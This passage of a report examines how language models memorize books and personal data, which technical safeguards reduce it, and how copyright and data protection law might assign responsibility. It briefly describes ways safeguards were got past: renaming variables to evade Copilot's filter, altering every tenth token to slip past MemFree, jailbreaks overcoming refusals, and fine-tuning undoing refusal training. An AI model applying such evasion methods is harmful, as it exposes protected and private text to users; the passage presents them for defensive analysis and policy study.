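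Deduplication has such a large effect because memorization rises much faster than the number of copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that occurs once. In their own comparison, models trained on deduplicated data reproduced about 20 times less training text.

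Deduplicating the training data helps most with a novel that many websites quote. It doesn't protect a phone number that appears only once, though models rarely generate such text. The number's owner could still be exposed if an attacker inferred that the number was in the training data. One of the three membership inference attacks that Kandpal and colleagues tried worked almost as well after deduplication.

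Deduplication also misses many altered copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted artificial passages into training data along with versions in which they replaced some tokens. A version with 10% of its tokens replaced added at least 60% as much to memorization as an exact copy. One with half its tokens replaced still added 13–19% as much.

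They then searched SlimPajama, a large dataset whose creators had already removed duplicate documents. On average, a passage with 1,000 exact copies there also had about 3,000 near-copies with roughly 10% of the tokens changed. If each near-copy counts for 0.6 of an exact copy, deleting all the exact repeats would leave the equivalent of 1,800 copies. This estimate is rough because the effect of each copy may change when there are thousands. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that such gaps in deduplication occur because a program fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes has to take shortcuts.

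Developers can also count duplicates before they fine-tune a model on new data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that in highly repetitive datasets, duplication explains most of what a model memorizes.

Deduplication changes the weights and lowers the risk of every claim that depends on memorized text, but it does not fully answer any of them. One copy of each work stays in the training data, so the developer has still copied the work, and the model may still memorize it.

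### Changing how the model trains

Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change a model, also affects the weights. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) called it the gold standard, but reported that it made models worse and that no leading large language model used it. Google has since trained a small model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy. The method suits the phone number in the third test case, but it does not answer a claim about the training itself, because the developer has still copied and processed the data.

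A less demanding method, called Goldfish loss, skips a small share of the tokens when it adjusts the weights. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens in that passage, so its output tends to depart from the original when it reaches one. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the method on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain books, that occurred up to 128 times in the training data. It scored the output's overlap with the original, with 1 being a complete match. After 128 repetitions, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most passages. Models trained with Goldfish loss, which skipped 2% of the tokens, stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on other tasks.

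Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, also uses Goldfish loss. According to *Apertus* (2025), its versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored about 0.18 on such passages, no higher than on unrelated Gutenberg texts, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. This is encouraging for developers who publish their weights, since they can't force users to run a filter. But unlike differential privacy, Goldfish loss offers no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried, and a score based on matching words would not detect a retelling of a protected plot.

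*Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models built for studying memorization, recommends two simpler practices. Developers can dilute sensitive text in a larger body of data and place it early in training so that later text weakens its influence. The researchers warn that dilution may not remove every copyright or privacy concern.

### Training a model to refuse

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to decline certain requests. This changes the weights but can leave memorized text in them, as Nasr and colleagues found when their attack on ChatGPT extracted text that ordinary prompts did not.

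Refusal rates vary widely. When *RECAP* (2025) prompted models with the openings of book passages, Claude 3.7 refused 96.2% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 85.2%, while GPT-4.1 refused 2.9% and DeepSeek-V3 refused 1.6%. Yet in experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied more readily than GPT-4.1. The two studies used different procedures, so a refusal rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model. A developer that cites a refusal rate in court should also supply the prompts. *RECAP* also found that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, overcame most refusals on every model.

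*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* argues that better refusals and filters may not solve the problem as long as developers train on copyrighted books and let customers fine-tune the resulting models, because fine-tuning can also undo refusal training. But a provider can block this route by keeping its weights private and not offering fine-tuning, which may be enough if only outputs count legally.

### Filtering the output

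An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. In 2022 GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues easily got around it. Copilot withheld a famous function from the video game *Quake* when they typed its opening lines, but supplied it when they turned those lines into comments or gave the variables French names.

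To study such filters systematically, they built MemFree, which blocks every exact match. Before adding a token to the text, MemFree checks whether it would complete a sequence of, for example, ten tokens from the training data. If so, it picks a different token. It looks the sequences up in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags a new one by mistake. An index of the repeated sequences in an 800-gigabyte training set took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

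MemFree still let near-copies through. When it blocks the most probable token, the next most probable is often a trivial variant, such as "&" for "and", after which the model can return to the memorized text. With a limit of ten tokens, changing every tenth token is enough to get past the filter. The output then matches the original in 45 of every 50 tokens, which is just within the five edits that Cooper and colleagues allow in their near-verbatim test. A filter could therefore reduce exact matches to zero while the chatbot outputs a whole chapter with small changes.

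Later filters rewrite the copied text. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, which searches a finished answer for quotations from a list of protected works, has a language model rewrite them, and repeats the search. The search ignores differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals. If a long quotation remains after several rounds, the system can decline to answer. With that option on, it guarantees that no verbatim quotation above a chosen length gets through.

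The researchers gave a model the first 200 tokens of news articles and measured the longest match between its output and the real continuation:

| Safeguard | Longest match, NewsSpan articles | Longest match, NewsQA articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 314 characters |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 542 characters | 575 characters |
| MemFree | 73 characters | 164 characters |
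| BloomScrub | 54 characters | 50 characters |

Instructions in the system prompt, the hidden text a developer adds to every conversation, did not shorten the longest match on either set. BloomScrub hardly affected the model's accuracy on factual questions, whereas MemFree lowered it by two to three percentage points.

Rewriting works well for news articles, because anyone may repeat the facts in them. With a novel, it may turn an obvious copy into a close paraphrase that still infringes copyright but no longer triggers the filter. BloomScrub would also miss a phone number, because it detects sequences of at least 25 characters.

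Other methods work inside the model as it generates text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, correct the model's calculations only where internal signals associated with verbatim recall are strong. Their method suppresses memorized text about as well as strong alternatives, and needs 10 to 100 times less computation than the alternatives that rely on optimization. But anyone who has the original weights can run the model without the correction.

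In the United States, filters and refusals may help a developer even if the weights contain a copy. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* quotes the Copyright Office as saying that the amount copied may count less against fair use if effective limits keep a model from outputting protected material. The same limits would support the argument that an inaccessible copy is trivial. Data protection law may fall between this approach and the Munich court's, because the CNIL accepts that filters can take the use of a deployed system outside the GDPR, but not the provider's model.

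### What unlearning can remove

Unlearning began as a way to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the whole model. Bogen and colleagues show that the word now covers two goals, removing data from a model and preventing certain outputs.

The surest way to remove data is to delete it and train a new model from scratch. Some methods organize training so that the developer has to repeat only part of it, but they can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Most methods for language models therefore adjust the finished model so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text. These changes can be fragile. In one case, further training on harmless, unrelated material restored a model's supposedly unlearned knowledge of biological hazards.

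Even true removal does not guarantee that the model never produces the text. A model may produce a deleted phone number because it has learned the format from other numbers. If it knows the first six digits that most people in a small town share, a random guess at the other four is right once in 10,000 attempts. Users can also put deleted information back into the conversation. For a character such as Spiderman, it isn't clear what to delete. Removing the official pictures leaves photographs of Halloween costumes, while removing everything about spiders, comics and the colors red and blue would damage the model.

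Preventing an output does not remove the data. A filter that recognizes Spiderman needs information about Spiderman, so the deployed system still contains that information even if the model does not.

### Erasure requests, injunctions and destruction

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to delete a whole model because one person asks. They mention that a developer could instead collect erasure requests and retrain the model periodically. Until the next retraining, the developer could delete the person's data from the training set and filter the model's outputs.

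Whether this is enough depends on the status of the weights. In the Hamburg Commissioner's view, the weights contain no personal data to erase. Under the EDPB's test, adjusting the model might be enough without truly removing the data, because the test depends on how likely someone is to obtain it. Suppression also has a precedent in a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The comparison is imperfect because the pages behind those results belonged to other people, whereas a developer controls its own weights.

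An injunction raises the same problem in copyright law. Under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper predict, a model no longer contains a copy of a novel once the text is hard to extract. An unlearning method that achieves this could satisfy an order to remove the novel, even if traces remain in the weights. The same method would not be enough under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which also covers future methods of reconstruction. A judge who orders a developer to "remove" a work should therefore specify either the files to leave out when training a new model or the extraction tests the existing model must pass.

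American courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. Lemley and Cooper see good fairness reasons against such orders. Destroying a model over a few memorized works would also eliminate its lawful uses. For an open-weight model, the order would not reach copies that other people have already downloaded. An order to filter the current model and leave the works out of the next one would be more proportionate, though the alleged copy would remain in use until then.

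Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts rather than demand perfect results. Many of the paper's contributors worked for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from such a standard. But the experiments on filters and retraining support the paper's technical point that nobody can promise perfect suppression.

### Data protection by design

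Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their processing, when they decide how to process data and while they process it. They must choose measures that suit the risk, but may consider the state of the art and the cost. By default, they may process only the personal data that each purpose requires.

Engineers have tried to turn this general duty into specific choices. The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, for example, proposed eight privacy design strategies in 2014. Four concern the data (minimise, hide, separate and aggregate) and four concern the organisation (inform, control, enforce and demonstrate). For a language model, minimising could mean deleting phone numbers before training, and differential privacy is close to aggregating. A procedure for erasure requests gives people control, and documented extraction tests demonstrate compliance.

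Filtering can conflict with erasure. To block a person's phone number, a filter has to recognize it, so the developer may have to keep the very data that the person wants erased. Storing a scrambled version, known as a hash, helps only if the scrambling uses a secret key. Otherwise, someone who obtains the stored hashes can scramble all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and see which ones match.

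Because Article 25 applies from the planning stage, it favors measures that developers take before training. Deduplication costs little and does not seem to make models worse, so a developer would struggle to justify omitting it. A developer could more easily cite cost as a reason not to train a very large model with differential privacy. But a developer that complies with Article 25 may still hold personal data in its model, and then it has to respect people's other rights.

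### Choosing one safeguard

A hypothetical developer is about to train a chatbot and can implement only one safeguard. The training data contains a popular novel and many quotations from it, thousands of copies of a standard licence, and one page with a private person's phone number. The chatbot may also falsely accuse a real man of a crime or write new stories about the novel's hero. The developer will keep the weights on its own servers.

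| What the developer treats as the harm | Best single safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any memorized text | Deduplication or Goldfish loss | The novel, and the licence, which needs no protection | The accusation and the new story; deduplication also leaves the phone number |
| An infringing copy in the weights | Excluding the novel and its near-copies, or licensing it | The novel, and perhaps the new story | The phone number and the accusation |
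| An infringing output | A filter that blocks or rewrites copied text | The novel | The new story, the phone number and the accusation |
| Personal data in the weights | Deleting contact details before training | The phone number | The accusation and both copyright problems |
| A harmful answer about a person | Checks on answers about named people | The phone number and the accusation | The phone number in the weights and both copyright problems |

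If the developer mainly fears a lawsuit in Munich, it should exclude or license the novel. If it expects American claims over outputs, a filter is cheaper, and the developer can add more works to it later without retraining the model. The new story is difficult to prevent in either case. A filter that detects the hero instead of matching text might catch it, but could also block a lawful parody.

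The last safeguard in the table is the least developed. A chatbot could, for instance, decline to say that a named person committed a crime unless it finds a reliable source. This would prevent some false accusations, but the chatbot would also refuse some legitimate questions.

Filters and checks on answers lose most of their value if the developer publishes the weights. The developer would then have to choose among measures taken before or during training, none of which reliably prevents the false accusation.

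The severity of a harm matters as well as its legal category. A false accusation of murder can do lasting damage to someone's life, while an occasional page from a bestseller probably costs its author very little. A developer that wants to prevent the worst harm to any individual should therefore choose the checks on answers about people, even though they would not improve its memorization score. The developer would still need a legal defense for the novel in its model's weights.

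## Where the law could attach responsibility: training, model or output

Developers choose their safeguards with the law in mind, but lawmakers could change the law to hold them responsible for what their systems output, for what their models contain, or for training on people's works at all. The choice determines who has a claim. J. K. Rowling could benefit from any of these rules, because Llama 3.1 70B was trained on the first *Harry Potter* book, encodes nearly all of it and can output it. Richard Kadrey would gain only from a rule about training, because the same model was trained on *Sandman Slim* but hardly memorized it.

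### Responsibility for outputs

Haviv and colleagues propose judging generative AI by the risk that its outputs infringe copyright. They would use benchmarks to show developers where to reduce that risk, and leave courts to decide whether a particular output infringes. A regulator could apply this by requiring developers to test their chatbots regularly with many kinds of prompts, look for retellings as well as verbatim copies, and deal first with the protected works that appear most often.

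Such a rule applies to the copies that readers receive. It could cover the new story about a protected character but would not cover a recited software licence. Nobody would have to decide what the weights contain. Haviv and colleagues accept that authors have legitimate concerns about consent and payment, but would leave these to separate regulation or contracts. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, likewise argues that creators keep their rights over outputs no matter how freely the law permits training. Meta, which has faced lawsuits over its own training, funded Biga's work.

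An output rule is weak because rightholders seldom see the outputs. Long copied passages are rare in ordinary answers, but a novelist whose chapter appeared in one would probably never find out. The provider could look for such copies only by searching its users' private conversations.

When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer can't see the output or apply its own filters to it. The developer also can't recall the weights if it later discovers a problem. An author could sue the user, but a lawsuit is hardly worthwhile over one private copy.

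An output rule can also restrict users too much, because a cautious developer will block more than the law requires. The law professor Matthew Sag expects AI companies to combine filters with licences, much as YouTube's Content ID system lets rightholders block or earn money from uploaded videos. AI companies would pay for permission to switch off the filter for a particular character. Authors Alliance thinks this prediction is probably right but would regret the result, since large companies would decide what people can make. It prefers the legal scholar Katrina Geddes's proposal to protect private, non-commercial use, roughly as people are free to sketch in a notebook. The proposal would not protect someone who published a daily comic about Snoopy as a detective. This distinction is attractive in law, but a filter would struggle to apply it because it can't detect what the user will do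 with a picture.

### Responsibility for the model

If the weights are a copy, a rightholder can prove the copying once, from the model, without finding individual outputs. The claim can also cover a model trained abroad if someone stores or offers it in the country where the rightholder sues. Developers would have a reason to reduce memorization during training.

Lemley and Cooper point out that every new copy of a model would also copy the works it has memorized. Suppose two companies train identical models that have memorized the same novels. One runs its model on 1,000 of its own machines, while the other publishes the weights and a million people download them. The second company's decision has led to a thousand times as many copies. Lemley and Cooper expect open-weight developers to face greater potential damages for this reason, and they see no policy justification for it.

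A successful American claimant may choose statutory damages, which a court awards once per work against each infringer, however many copies that infringer made. A million downloads of Llama would therefore not multiply Meta's statutory damages for one book, but they could increase damages based on the author's actual losses. The people who downloaded the model could also be liable. A university that downloaded Llama for medical research would have copied *Harry Potter* without wanting to, and would need a defense such as fair use.

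Publishing a model does not make it memorize more, as Lemley and Cooper rightly say, but it does remove the filters that would otherwise keep memorized text from users. The law may therefore have some reason to treat open-weight models differently. The effect on research is a stronger argument against doing so. Cooper and colleagues could measure the memorization of whole books because Meta had published the weights. If the law drives developers to keep their weights private, outsiders will find it harder to discover what models have memorized.

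Lemley and Cooper call their reading of the law unsatisfying because the answer varies with the model and the book, and because a developer could be liable for a copy that no user ever sees. They suggest several ways to move to a rule based on infringing outputs.

Congress could limit copyright to copies that actually reach people. Lemley and Cooper would delete the word "reproduced" from the Copyright Act's definition of copies, which would then cover only objects from which a work can be perceived or otherwise communicated. That may not be enough, because the Act also covers works perceived with the help of a machine, and a user can read *Harry Potter* by typing a few words into Llama. Congress would also have to require that somebody had actually perceived the work. But that requirement would protect much more than model weights, because a company might escape liability for a library of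 pirated books that none of its employees had opened.

Courts could instead read the word "fixed" narrowly. They have held that the few seconds of video in a streaming service's buffer do not last long enough to count as a copy. Lemley and Cooper see a broader principle in these cases, that a brief intermediate version should not count if nobody can perceive or use it by itself. They acknowledge that weights last much longer than a buffer, which is a serious difficulty because the statute makes duration part of the definition of fixation. Courts might more easily excuse an inaccessible copy as trivial. Lemley and Cooper hesitate to ask Congress for help because they fear industry lobbying would make the Act worse.

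### Responsibility for training

Many authors object to the training itself, whether or not a model memorizes their work. They argue that a company that builds a commercial product from their books should ask first and pay. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to the UK Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures, calls for developers to disclose the works they use in enough detail for creators to enforce their rights and negotiate licences. Disclosure would help Kadrey as much as Rowling, and nobody would have to extract text from a model to prove a claim.

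Such claims can succeed in the United States too. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a federal court in Delaware rejected a fair use defense for training a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. Lemley and Cooper explain that the court did so mainly because Ross was developing a substitute for Thomson Reuters' own product. Other American judges have been less receptive to such claims when the product was a general language model, ruling in favor of Anthropic and Meta.

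Individual licences are practical for a large news archive but not for everything on the web. Lemley and Cooper cite the law professor Pamela Samuelson, who argues that each book adds so small and uncertain an amount to a model that negotiating would cost too much. If a licence for an obscure novel were worth $20, an hour of a lawyer's time would cost many times that. Advocate General Szpunar accepts in *Like Company* that free training would reduce licensing revenue and that individual licences would be costly to negotiate. According to Schrepel, he adds that a fixed tariff may work better in such cases.

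The EU's text and data mining exception shifts the burden to owners by letting developers train unless the owner opts out. Biga defends this as a compromise that spares developers from licensing every item while leaving owners some control, but admits that no rule can give both sides all they want. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of positions for a European Commission consultation, says there is no agreed standard for opting out and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, and proposes an EU registry. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology-industry project, warns against mandating ineffective opt-out mechanisms and favors international standards. All three want opt-outs that machines can read reliably, and disagree mainly about who should design them and how much to demand of developers.

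An opt-out is also of little use to rightsholders who lose too much by using it. Szpunar believes that publishers have strong bargaining power because chatbots depend on their news. Schrepel disagrees, since a publisher that blocks Google's bots may lose search traffic, while Google can use another publisher's articles to answer questions. Schrepel's argument is more convincing for general news than for exclusive reports. Novelists have a different problem, because a notice on an author's website does not cover quotations on thousands of other pages. A registry would help only if developers also searched their data for the registered works.

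Lawmakers could instead let developers train models but require them to pay. A 2022 Belgian law does something similar for streaming and content-sharing services. It gives authors and performers a right to payment that they keep even after assigning their exclusive rights to a producer, and collecting societies claim the money for them. In an Opinion of 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar found that EU law does not in principle prevent this (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). He says authors must remain free to allow the use without charge, and he considers some of the law's detailed rules unlawful.

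The case does not concern AI, and the Belgian system would be hard to copy exactly because a streaming service can count how often people play a song, but nobody can yet say how much one novel contributed to a language model. Extraction scores would be a poor way to divide the money. Rowling would receive a great deal and Kadrey almost nothing, and authors could increase their share by posting their work on more websites, because repeated text is easier to extract. Creative Commons would avoid the problem with a levy that supports open information generally and gives individuals no right to payment. That would be simpler to run, but a novelist might receive nothing from it.

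The UK government has not yet chosen among these options. In March 2026 it announced that it no longer preferred an opt-out system. In October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the committee for culture and media, complained in a House of Commons letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government still had not said what it would do instead. She asked how it was supporting collective licensing, in which one organization grants licences for many authors, and when it would publish a promised review of how creators can control their work online. In its August reply to the petition, the government had promised only that this review would consider best practice on disclosing training data.

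### What the EU requires now

The EU's AI Act combines duties about training with a duty to have a copyright policy, and a voluntary code shows developers how to comply. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, set out these main commitments:

- Developers don't bypass paywalls when collecting web data, and they exclude sites that courts or authorities have recognized as persistent commercial infringers.
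- Their web crawlers obey robots.txt and other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs.
- They use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way.
- They prohibit infringing uses in their terms and handle complaints from rightholders.

The code also encourages companies that run search engines to make sure opting out of training does not hurt a website's place in search results. That addresses Schrepel's concern, but only as a recommendation.

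The commitment on outputs applies whether a developer uses the model in its own chatbot or supplies it to another company, so a filter on the developer's own website may not be enough. According to Communia (2025), an organization that campaigns for the public domain, open-source developers have to warn users about infringing uses in the documentation rather than prohibit them. The code still requires these developers to use technical safeguards, which will mostly have to be measures such as deduplication. Its requirements are lighter for small companies.

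None of this settles whether weights are a copy, and the code sets no limit on memorization. The code also states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law. OpenAI signed the code, but it could follow every measure and still lose a case like the one in Munich over song lyrics.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, although much of the best evidence of memorized books comes from Meta's Llama models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Companies that did not sign must still obey the AI Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way.

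The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. They include publishing a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

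Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* gives a later deadline, 2 August 2027, for models that were on the market before August 2025, which include Llama 3.1. Fines do not compensate authors, who still have to bring their own copyright claims. A summary of the training data could help them only if it is detailed enough to identify their works.

### Whether one definition could serve copyright and data protection

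Lawmakers would struggle to write one definition of memorized content that works for both novels and phone numbers, although it would let developers run one set of tests and report one result. A definition that requires 50 matching tokens would miss a phone number, and one short enough to include it would also cover many stock phrases. A definition that covered "protected or personal content" would avoid this problem only by combining two separate definitions.

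Copyright infringement requires copying, while data protection law also covers statements that a model invents, such as a false accusation of a crime. No licence or opt-out could prevent such an accusation, and only a rule about outputs directly helps the person accused.

The rights also belong to different people. A newspaper can license an article to a developer, but it cannot give up the privacy rights of a private person whose phone number appears in it. That person has no say over who may copy the reporter's prose. The protections also last for different periods. Copyright in a biography usually continues for decades after its author dies, while the GDPR stops protecting its subject when the subject dies.

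The remedies also differ, because payment can satisfy many authors, but someone whose home address a chatbot reveals needs the chatbot to stop revealing it. Creative Commons makes a similar distinction for deepfakes, arguing that personality rights protect people better than copyright does. Szpunar cautions that intellectual property law can deal with only a small part of AI's social and economic consequences.

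Copyright and data protection authorities could still use the same measurements. A developer could report the prompt, the decoding method, the number of attempts and the extraction probability in the same format for a novel and for a phone number. Each authority would then apply its own threshold, since an extraction probability of 0.1% may be tolerable for one page of a bestseller but not for the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.
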